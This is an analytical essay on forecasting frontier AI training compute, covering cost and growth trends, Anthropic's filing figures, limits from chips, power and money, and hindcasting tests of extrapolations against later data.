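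The figures above are enough to reproduce the argument. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows by a factor of 11.5 a year. If chips also provide 1.38 times as much compute per dollar each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues used for depreciation, costs grow by a factor of 8.4 a year. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017, cost $600,000. At that growth rate, the record cost would have passed $1 billion in 2021 and $33 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, in spring 2026.

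This kind of argument gives the latest date a trend can end, but the trend may end much earlier. After five years of such growth, the most expensive model would have cost $25 billion. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, some 600 times less, so the old trend had ended long before costs could approach the size of the economy. The argument also can't be used to predict whether growth will then slow or stop. AI could keep improving in either case, because algorithms can get better without bigger training runs.

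The current trend cannot continue indefinitely either. At $2 a chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million in mid-2025. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5 times a year, it would equal today's annual US GDP in about 2034. A forecast that extends this rate to 2040 is wrong unless AI makes the economy vastly larger, but judging a forecast for 2029 requires a closer look at the limits.

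### What Anthropic's accounts can replace

Company accounts are better evidence about spending than any of these estimates. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic amended its filing for a stock market listing to add results through September. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. The nine-month figure was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares the third-quarter rate of close to $40 billion a year with $433 million in all of 2023.

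Companies listing in the US normally have to get their full-year accounts audited, but not their quarterly ones, so the 2026 figures carry less assurance than those for 2025. They are still far better than what forecasters had before. Epoch AI had to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses from press reports. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to projected revenue of $4.5 billion and got $9.7 billion. The revenue projection was close to the actual figure, which Sacra gives as $4.585 billion.

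Anthropic's IPO filing can replace estimates of the company's total spending and how fast that spending is growing, and it gives some idea of how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, while an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. The figures don't include the cost of any one training run or the number of operations it took.

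A forecaster can still use them to roughly estimate the size of Anthropic's undisclosed runs. Suppose research and development took about $6 billion, or two-thirds of the half-year bill, and final training runs took 10 to 23 per cent of that $6 billion, as they have at other companies. Final runs would then have cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. At the $140 million per 10²⁶ FLOP calculated earlier, that would buy between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, spread over however many models Anthropic trained. Anthropic also rents TPUs and Amazon's chips, whose prices may be quite different from that rate, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

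Spending can also grow faster than compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the third-quarter loss, which followed a second-quarter profit of $974 million, to capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. That $5 billion is about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic describes this capacity as more expensive than its usual supply. A deal that Epoch AI reported in May gives an idea of the prices. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the full amount paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, but the deal includes some of the second site, so the true price is lower by an unknown amount.

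The filing also shows that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If spending keeps quadrupling each year, compute will cost about $101 billion over those months, so the existing contracts would cover a little under 70 per cent of it. The contracts therefore support the trend for another year, but not for much longer. Anthropic expects to pay about $448 billion of the total before 2031, whereas quadrupling each year until then would require spending around $12 trillion. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but the $895 billion is not evidence that the current growth rate will last until 2030.

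### How long training runs can keep getting longer

Growth in training compute comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs, each with its own limits. On a logarithmic scale, where the shares add up, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth since 2018, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the top 5 models, Epoch AI found that more chips accounted for 48 per cent. Better utilisation may have multiplied compute by a further 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had utilisation figures.

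Run length will probably reach its limit first. A developer that starts early gets more computing time but has to use older chips and algorithms. Suppose the model has to be finished by a fixed date and training takes *L* years. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful compute is

useful compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times per dollar. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress shortens the best run. If algorithms improve 3.5 times a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, it is 7.7 months.

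Among 38 frontier language models, training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that training time will reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so it may already have done so.

A developer that wanted a larger run could also exceed the nine-month limit without losing much useful compute. According to the formula, a 12-month run gets 94 per cent of the useful compute of the best run, and an 18-month run gets 70 per cent. The drawback is that competitors would release newer models in the meantime. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run, which removes one of the reasons for keeping it short.

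### The share of the world's chips

Once runs stop getting longer, a cluster's computing power has to grow as fast as the compute used per run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will soon grow at the same rate. If compute per run grows 5 times a year, a run's share of the world's supply would then have to double every year.

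Starting from 1 per cent, the share reaches 100 per cent after log(100) ÷ log(2), or 6.6 years. Other growth rates give very different answers:

| Growth of the largest run | Growth of its share | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | 1.44× a year | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 4× a year | 1.6× a year | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 5× a year | 2× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
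| 6× a year | 2.4× a year | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |

One per cent of the world's capacity is a realistic starting point for the share that a single training run would use. A run in December 2026 that continued the trend from Grok 4 would take about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing it in nine months at 40 per cent utilisation would require the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of around 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install, and that the total had been tripling each year. If it tripled again in 2026, the run would use 1.1 per cent of the world's capacity.

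No developer could get anywhere near all of the world's operating AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it for all its work. A single run that took 10 per cent would use nearly as large a share as the whole company did then. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold each year, it would reach 10 per cent in early 2030.

Companies can increase their share of the world's compute for a while. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80 per cent in three years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's total.

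Supply growth is uncertain too. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs. A growth rate taken from any single quarter would be badly misleading.

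### Sites, electricity and money

Chips also need a building and a power supply. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, about three times what the on-trend run of December 2026 would need. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the trend continued, a nine-month run finishing that month would need about 3 million from spring 2027, before Hyperion reaches its full size. A run finishing a year later would need 15 million.

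A run of that size would need either several sites working together or a data centre four times as large as Hyperion. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so any site that will be ready by the end of 2028 should already be under construction or close to it. Forecasters can therefore check the next two years of a trend against building projects, but beyond that they have to rely on company plans.

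OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of the electricity needed. Epoch AI reports that the company's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while its computing power rose about 17-fold, so computing power per gigawatt grew by about a third a year. If that continues, 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2029 would draw about 7 gigawatts, well over three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, so electricity doesn't rule out such a run, but it would use a large part of the company's supply for most of a year.

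Money looks like the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of US economic output, and says this spending already takes most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Those companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying that growth factor of 1.7 by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips gives about 2.5, which matches the growth rate of new computing power, so the supply and spending figures support each other.

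Expanding the supply fourfold each year, as OpenAI has been doing, would require investment to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or 2.7, a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US economy. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect a sudden stop otherwise, because even a constant budget keeps adding chips for years and each new generation is better. Frontier compute is more likely to grow at a rate closer to 2.5 times a year than 5, some time after the leading companies run out of room to expand.

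### Experiments, reinforcement learning and customers

A company can also make its largest run bigger by taking compute from other work instead of buying more. Final training runs use a surprisingly small share of the total. Epoch AI compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The spending figures for the two Chinese companies came from their stock market listing documents.

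| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models, whose cost is very uncertain. Excluding that family lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on video.

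These results imply total research compute spending of 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, while Cottier and colleagues allowed for only 1.2 to 4 times the final run's compute. But Cottier and colleagues estimated the development of one model, whereas Epoch AI counted a company's whole research budget, including work for future models. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of actual operations is probably smaller than their share of spending. Still, a forecaster who doubles the cost of a final run to estimate a company's research budget will probably be far too low.

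If OpenAI had moved all its research compute into final runs in 2024, it could have made them about ten times larger in total. That equals 17 months of growth at a rate of 5 times a year, and the company could make this shift only once. It would also have had to stop the experiments it uses to decide which large runs are worth doing. GPT-5 shows that a company can also do the opposite and put its compute into research while the final run gets smaller.

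Reinforcement learning makes the conversion from FLOP to dollars less reliable, because the model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pre-training using the main text's range, and about 7 times as much using the appendix's. If a developer moved from pure pre-training to an equal split of operations between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the same number of FLOP would cost between 1.6 and 4 times as much. Cost would then grow faster than the rate calculated by dividing by 1.49, at least until the split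 stabilised.

AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that share falls again, the largest training run must either grow more slowly than the company's total compute or leave a smaller share of research compute for experiments. Better hardware makes up for some of this. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Companies can therefore serve many more users with the same share of their chips, but demand can grow even faster. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that it did in the third quarter of 2026.

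## Testing an extrapolation against later data

A curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. A cubic curve passes exactly through the four record-setting models used earlier to calculate a growth rate: GPT-3, PaLM, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3. Extended to January 2030, the same curve predicts a record training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than PaLM used in 2022. The exact fit is no evidence for the forecast, because a cubic has four adjustable numbers and can fit any four points.

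More sensible formulas can fail in the same way. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. One, which they credit to Nordhaus, makes cost depend on both the date and the total produced so far. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Production usually grows steadily over time, so past costs give little basis for separating the effect of production from the effect of time.

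### Forecasting from the past

Testing a forecasting method properly requires data that weren't used to fit it. The simplest test, called retrodiction, is to fit the trend to all but the latest years and compare its predictions for those years with what happened. But a good result from a single cutoff date may be luck. Hindcasting repeats the test from many past dates, each time using only the data from before that date.

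The record-setting models are enough for a small example. Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts of Epoch AI's data, reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate was now for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose that at each record a forecaster calculates the average growth rate since GPT-3 and extends it to the date of the next record in the table:

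| Forecast made at | Growth rate used | Model to predict | Forecast (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error | Error if assuming no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 3.1× a year | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0× too low | 20× too low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 4.2× a year | Grok 3 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2× too low | 7× too low |
| Grok 3, 2025 | 4.4× a year | Grok 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2× too high | 1.4× too low |
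| Grok 4, 2025 | 4.2× a year | GPT-6 Astra | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.9× too high | 1.9× too low |

The last column gives a naive forecast, which takes no analysis and assumes no growth. Any method worth using should beat it. The trend's typical error here is a factor of 2.2 (the root mean square on a logarithmic scale), compared with 6.2 for the naive forecast. In the latest case, though, the naive forecast would have been more accurate. A fairer test would use fixed dates, such as every 1 January, because nobody knew in advance when the next record would come.

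Later information can easily leak into such tests. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute about 300-fold, so a fit to today's database differs from the one a forecaster would have made in 2018. Some older models are in the database only because researchers cited them heavily in later years. A forecaster who tries several methods and reports the one that did best has also used the later data. Using a copy of the data saved at the forecast date and choosing the method in advance prevent most of this.

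The quantity being forecast also needs a fixed definition. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the compute figures don't adjust for number format. If developers switch to shorter numbers, the same chips perform more operations in the same time. The record could then rise even if nobody bought more chips or trained for longer.

Forecasts that give intervals should also be tested on how often those intervals contain the outcome. For 90 per cent intervals, this should be nine times out of ten. Ten independent outcomes provide only a weak test, because intervals that contain the outcome just 70 per cent of the time in the long run will still contain nine or more of the ten about 15 per cent of the time. Width matters too, because an interval that covers every conceivable value will always contain the outcome but is no use as a forecast.

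*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses a more detailed check, the probability integral transform, which finds each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Too many percentiles near both ends mean the intervals were too narrow, and a cluster at one end means the forecasts were biased.

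### OpenAI's trend of 2018

The best-known compute trend stopped holding almost as soon as it was published. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", covered 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI aimed to estimate each figure to within a factor of 2 to 3. Where it could, it made one estimate from operation counts and another from chip time. For AlexNet, the two agreed to within 10 per cent, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

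OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but that nobody should be confident it would stop soon. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending on training runs still had plenty of room to grow.

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in May 2020 should have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, or 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 270 times less. Reading the trend off OpenAI's chart gives a smaller gap, but an on-trend run in early 2021 would still have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute. The compute used in the largest run doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. A single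 on-trend run would have cost somewhere between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 probably cost $5 million to $12 million.

Errors of a factor of 2 or 3 in the data can't explain a gap of 100. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero is less certain than that, however. With Epoch AI's later figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compute grew only about fourfold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, close to the rates that forecasters use now. But growth still appears to slow if AlphaGo Zero is left out. OpenAI put a Google translation system from 2016 at about 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which means elevenfold growth a year since AlexNet. From that system to GPT-3, growth was less than threefold a year. The translation figure is also rough, because OpenAI reached it by multiplying a smaller estimate by about 32 to allow for the production version's larger dataset. Growth almost certainly slowed, but the estimated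 size of the slowdown depends on these two uncertain figures.

OpenAI's own account of the period helps explain why. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Researchers could achieve that increase by learning to run chips in parallel, often using chips somebody already owned, but another hundredfold increase meant buying more.

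Two critics doubted the trend early on. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that it would meet physical and financial limits within the decade. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support pessimism. If compute had grown faster than people realised, the growth was harder to sustain, and each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. He expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed. Both were right that the trend was unsustainable, although growth slowed long before it reached any hard limit. Garfinkel's expectation about progress has proved less accurate, because AI kept improving quickly while compute grew at less than half the old rate.

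### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

In May 2024, Epoch AI checked its growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the two largest models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The results were close. But Epoch AI had fitted the rate to data that included both models, so the check mainly shows that the rate describes growth during that period.

Epoch AI also reported what it would have found with data from before GPT-3 alone. All notable models gave 3.2 times a year and frontier models gave 6.9. Here are all four rates, starting from 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and extended to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4:

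| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Error for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× a year | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.4× too low |
| 4× a year | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4× too low |
| 5× a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.2× too high |
| 6.9× a year | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 11× too high |
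| Estimated compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | |

The two rates available to a forecaster in 2020 gave much less accurate forecasts than the two that Epoch AI calculated later. Epoch AI calls the earlier rates reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That is true of the range between their forecasts, but by July 2025 the top of that range is about 50 times the bottom.

The 90 per cent intervals also excluded the later growth rate. They were 2.7 to 3.8 for the notable-model rate and 5.9 to 8.0 for the frontier rate, but the record grew by a factor of 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Neither interval was meant as a range for future growth, and a forecaster who treats them as one will be overconfident.

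A very crude rule, a straight line from AlexNet to GPT-3 that ignores every model in between, would have done about as well as the better of the two rates. It rises by a factor of 5.7 a year and gives 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, about four times too high. OpenAI's old rate, restarted from GPT-3, would have given about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 150 times too high.

The real test of Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year is data from after its publication. Growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra would have brought the largest training run to between 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the forecast was good over the 14 months after publication. But xAI trained both Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the forecast's accuracy depended on one company's decision to build a very large cluster quickly.

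### The record in late 2026

If the compute record had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, as in Epoch AI's trend, it would reach 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. Annual growth of 4 or 6 times, the ends of Epoch's interval, would give 3.5 × 10²⁷ or 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, used about a fifth of the central projection. It used 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4 and came 14 months later, so the known record grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

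The shortfall looks smaller from an earlier starting point. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, the compute record grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and extrapolating from GPT-3 at a factor of 4 a year gives a figure for September 2026 that is only twice Astra's. Astra's compute is also an estimate. If the true figure were 3.5 times higher, the model would have been on the fivefold trend at release.

Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Our World in Data notes that many of the newest leading models still have no compute figure. There were also enough chips for an undisclosed run on the fivefold trend. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had more than three times the number needed, though it also used them for other work.

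In December, Anthropic filled part of this gap. Its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training.

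This is better evidence than any outside estimate, and it suggests smaller runs. Most of the missing figures for Anthropic's models were at least 48 times below the fivefold trend's December level. A forecaster might have assumed they were near the top of the trend, because Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He lowered his estimate for the series in a reply to backslashN.

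But McCandlish said "most", so there may be exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also guesses that a pre-training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, even that run will be only about a quarter of the size the fivefold trend implies for that month.

The statement is also relevant to Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If the known count falls short, missing disclosures won't be the only reason, because most of this year's Claude models didn't exceed that threshold.

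So the shortfall probably reflects slower growth as well as less disclosure. The evidence of slower growth is direct for Anthropic but much weaker for Google and OpenAI, which could have trained large models and kept them for internal use. Developers also had reasons to put less compute into their largest runs for a while. Transformer quotes a post by Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, that pre-training "isn't dead" but is waiting for reasoning methods to reach the same diminishing returns. On that view, growth should pick up again once the improvements that need less compute run out.

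In 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 had taken less. GPT-6 Astra did take more. But Epoch AI had forecast only the direction of the change, and the numerical trend was too high by a factor of more than three when Astra came out.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A few record-setting models can't show how large forecast errors usually are. Researchers who study technology costs can run the same test on dozens of technologies and combine the results.

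For each past year in turn, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast costs for all the later years. The two best formulas were Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, and Moore's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law did slightly better, but forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

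Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecast was. Using solar power costs up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of 2 in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about 5.

Two methods that agree can also both be wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws and found that in the vast majority of cases they had the same sign and a similar size. Production tends to grow exponentially, so the two laws give almost the same forecast. AI spending and chip supply are linked in much the same way, since both grow with the same investment. Agreement between forecasts based on them is a useful check on the arithmetic but weak evidence that the trend will last.

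Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned these results into a formula for the error. An ordinary fitted line treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so the next point should fall back near the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

this year's logarithm = last year's logarithm + average growth + this year's shock

Here shocks are permanent. If a company doubles the record unexpectedly, the forecast for every later year also doubles. The forecaster estimates average growth from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years from the latest value. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the forecast error is

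σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variance of the forecast error has two parts. The first comes from the *τ* future shocks, each with variance σ², and these variances add up. The second comes from the uncertain growth rate. An average of *m* changes has a variance of σ²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies the error by *τ* and the variance by *τ*². Future shocks therefore matter more than the uncertain growth rate for forecasts shorter than *m* years, and less for longer ones.

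If σ is 0.3 orders of magnitude, a typical shock doubles or halves compute. With *m* = 10, the standard deviation at three years is then 0.3 × √(3 + 0.9) = 0.59 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.9.

| Horizon | Typical error | Typical error if the variance is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 3 years | 3.9× | 6.9× |
| 5 years | 6.6× | 15× |
| 10 years | 22× | 79× |

The last column is included because real errors are larger than the simple formula implies. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated over time, with good years tending to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors matched the predicted distribution well.

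That match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the strength of the link between successive shocks to fit the observed errors. When they estimated it from the cost data alone, the link was much weaker and the predicted errors were too small. They also dropped the 13 of the original 66 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, and a forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones those would be.

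Using more historical data improved the forecasts in these tests, up to the 16 years examined. Growth rates seem to have been stable enough for old data to remain useful. The measured errors already include the effects of the sudden breaks that occurred.

This gives much wider ranges than those that usually accompany compute trends. Over five years, Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year allows an error of a factor of 2.8 either way. With σ = 0.3 and *m* = 10, a 90 per cent interval allows a factor of 22 either way. Fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 3,100 in five years, but the interval would run from 140 to 70,000.

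The formula also helps judge the shortfall in late 2026. For a forecast made at Grok 4's release and checked 17 months later, the typical error is a factor of 2.4. The December record is below the fivefold trend by a factor of 5.1, or 1.9 standard deviations. A miss at least that large in either direction would happen about one time in 16, or one time in five if the variance is twice as large. The shortfall is therefore a reason to suspect that the trend has changed, but it isn't strong evidence by itself.

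### Applying the formula to company budgets

The value of σ here is only illustrative. The steps between the six record-setting models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra in the hindcasting example give a similar estimate, about 0.25 orders of magnitude, but five steps are far too few for it to be reliable. Farmer and Lafond solved this problem by combining data from many technologies, which isn't possible here because there is only one frontier of AI training.

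Their data suggest that the true standard deviation of the shocks may be higher, because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In their fitted line, the standard deviation is about three-quarters of the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. For growth by a factor of 5 a year, this gives a standard deviation of 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the typical error becomes a factor of 12 at three years and about 260 at ten. But this extrapolates their line far beyond its data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

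The costs of solar panels and chemicals depend on many producers, whose successes and failures partly cancel out. A training record is set by the largest of a handful of projects, so a single decision can move it. Such shocks are unlikely to follow the bell curve that the formula assumes. The record might stay unchanged for a year and then jump fivefold when a new data centre opens.

The formula also treats upward and downward shocks as equally likely. But limits on money and chip supply make a slowdown from fivefold growth more likely than a speed-up, at least over five or ten years. A forecaster should account for this by lowering the central forecast rather than only widening the interval.

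Developers may also slow down deliberately. According to Kaplan, Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on pre-training loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If they did, several large projects could stop at the same time. Nothing like that has happened in the years that the trend covers, so the size of past shocks is little help in estimating the effect.

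With errors this large, the record itself will take a long time to show a slowdown. Suppose growth at the top has fallen from 5 times a year to 2.5 times, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold chips is growing. With σ = 0.3 and *m* = 10, the record would take nearly four years to fall outside a 90 per cent interval around the fivefold trend, and by then the forecast would be about 13 times too high. Company spending and data centre construction would probably show the change sooner.

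## Judging a finished forecast

Most people who use a compute forecast did not make it and have no time to refit it, but they can check whether the forecaster has given them what they need to find mistakes. Sarma and colleagues want influential compute models to face the kind of scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models get, with outside challenges to the core assumptions, open sensitivity analyses and regular comparisons of predictions with outcomes. They count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so for now readers have to do much of the checking themselves.

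### Nine requirements

The last column refers to the three forecasting questions: the size of the largest runs, the compute needed for a given performance, and the cost.

| Requirement | Question to ask | Sign that it is not met | Essential for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated quantity and a rule for settling it | Which number, on which date, from which source? | Two careful readers could disagree about whether the forecast came true | All three |
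| Open data with an inclusion rule | Can I get the data and see why each model is in it? | A chart with no table behind it | Size, performance |
| An error for each figure | How far off could this number be? | Reported and guessed figures look alike | Performance, cost |
| An account of missing models | Which models have no figure, and could they change the slope? | The newest models are missing without comment | Size |
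| Results under other reasonable choices | What if the start date, sample or curve were different? | A single growth rate | All three |
| A test on data not used | Would the method have worked from an earlier date? | Only a measure of fit, such as R² | Size, performance |
| Comparison with controlled studies | Does a well-tuned model family give a similar exponent? | An exponent taken only from scattered papers | Performance |
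| A cause that could keep the trend going | Who will pay, and who will make the chips? | The only argument is that the line has been straight so far | Size, cost |
| A dated version | Can I read the forecast as it stood on the day? | The page changes and nobody keeps the old one | All three |

Knowing the size of the errors is essential for performance forecasts, because random errors in compute flatten the fitted line, and for cost forecasts, because an error in the price directly changes the estimated cost. Missing data does the most harm to forecasts of the largest runs, because the newest closed models are the ones without figures, as Costa's audit found.

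Some published work already meets some of the items on the list. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on a forecasting site, fixes the quantity and date in its title, takes forecasts until the day before that date and is due to be settled a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines its unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, names the five chip designers it covers and explains that it counts delivered chips, which may not be running yet. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that the debatable choice to count the chips cloud companies use to sell a developer's models could change that developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent.

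The yearly State of AI Report is a useful example of how to score forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The hit rate of 48 per cent is hard to interpret without stated probabilities, because a forecaster can raise it by predicting only likely events.

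### The compute forecast behind "AI 2027"

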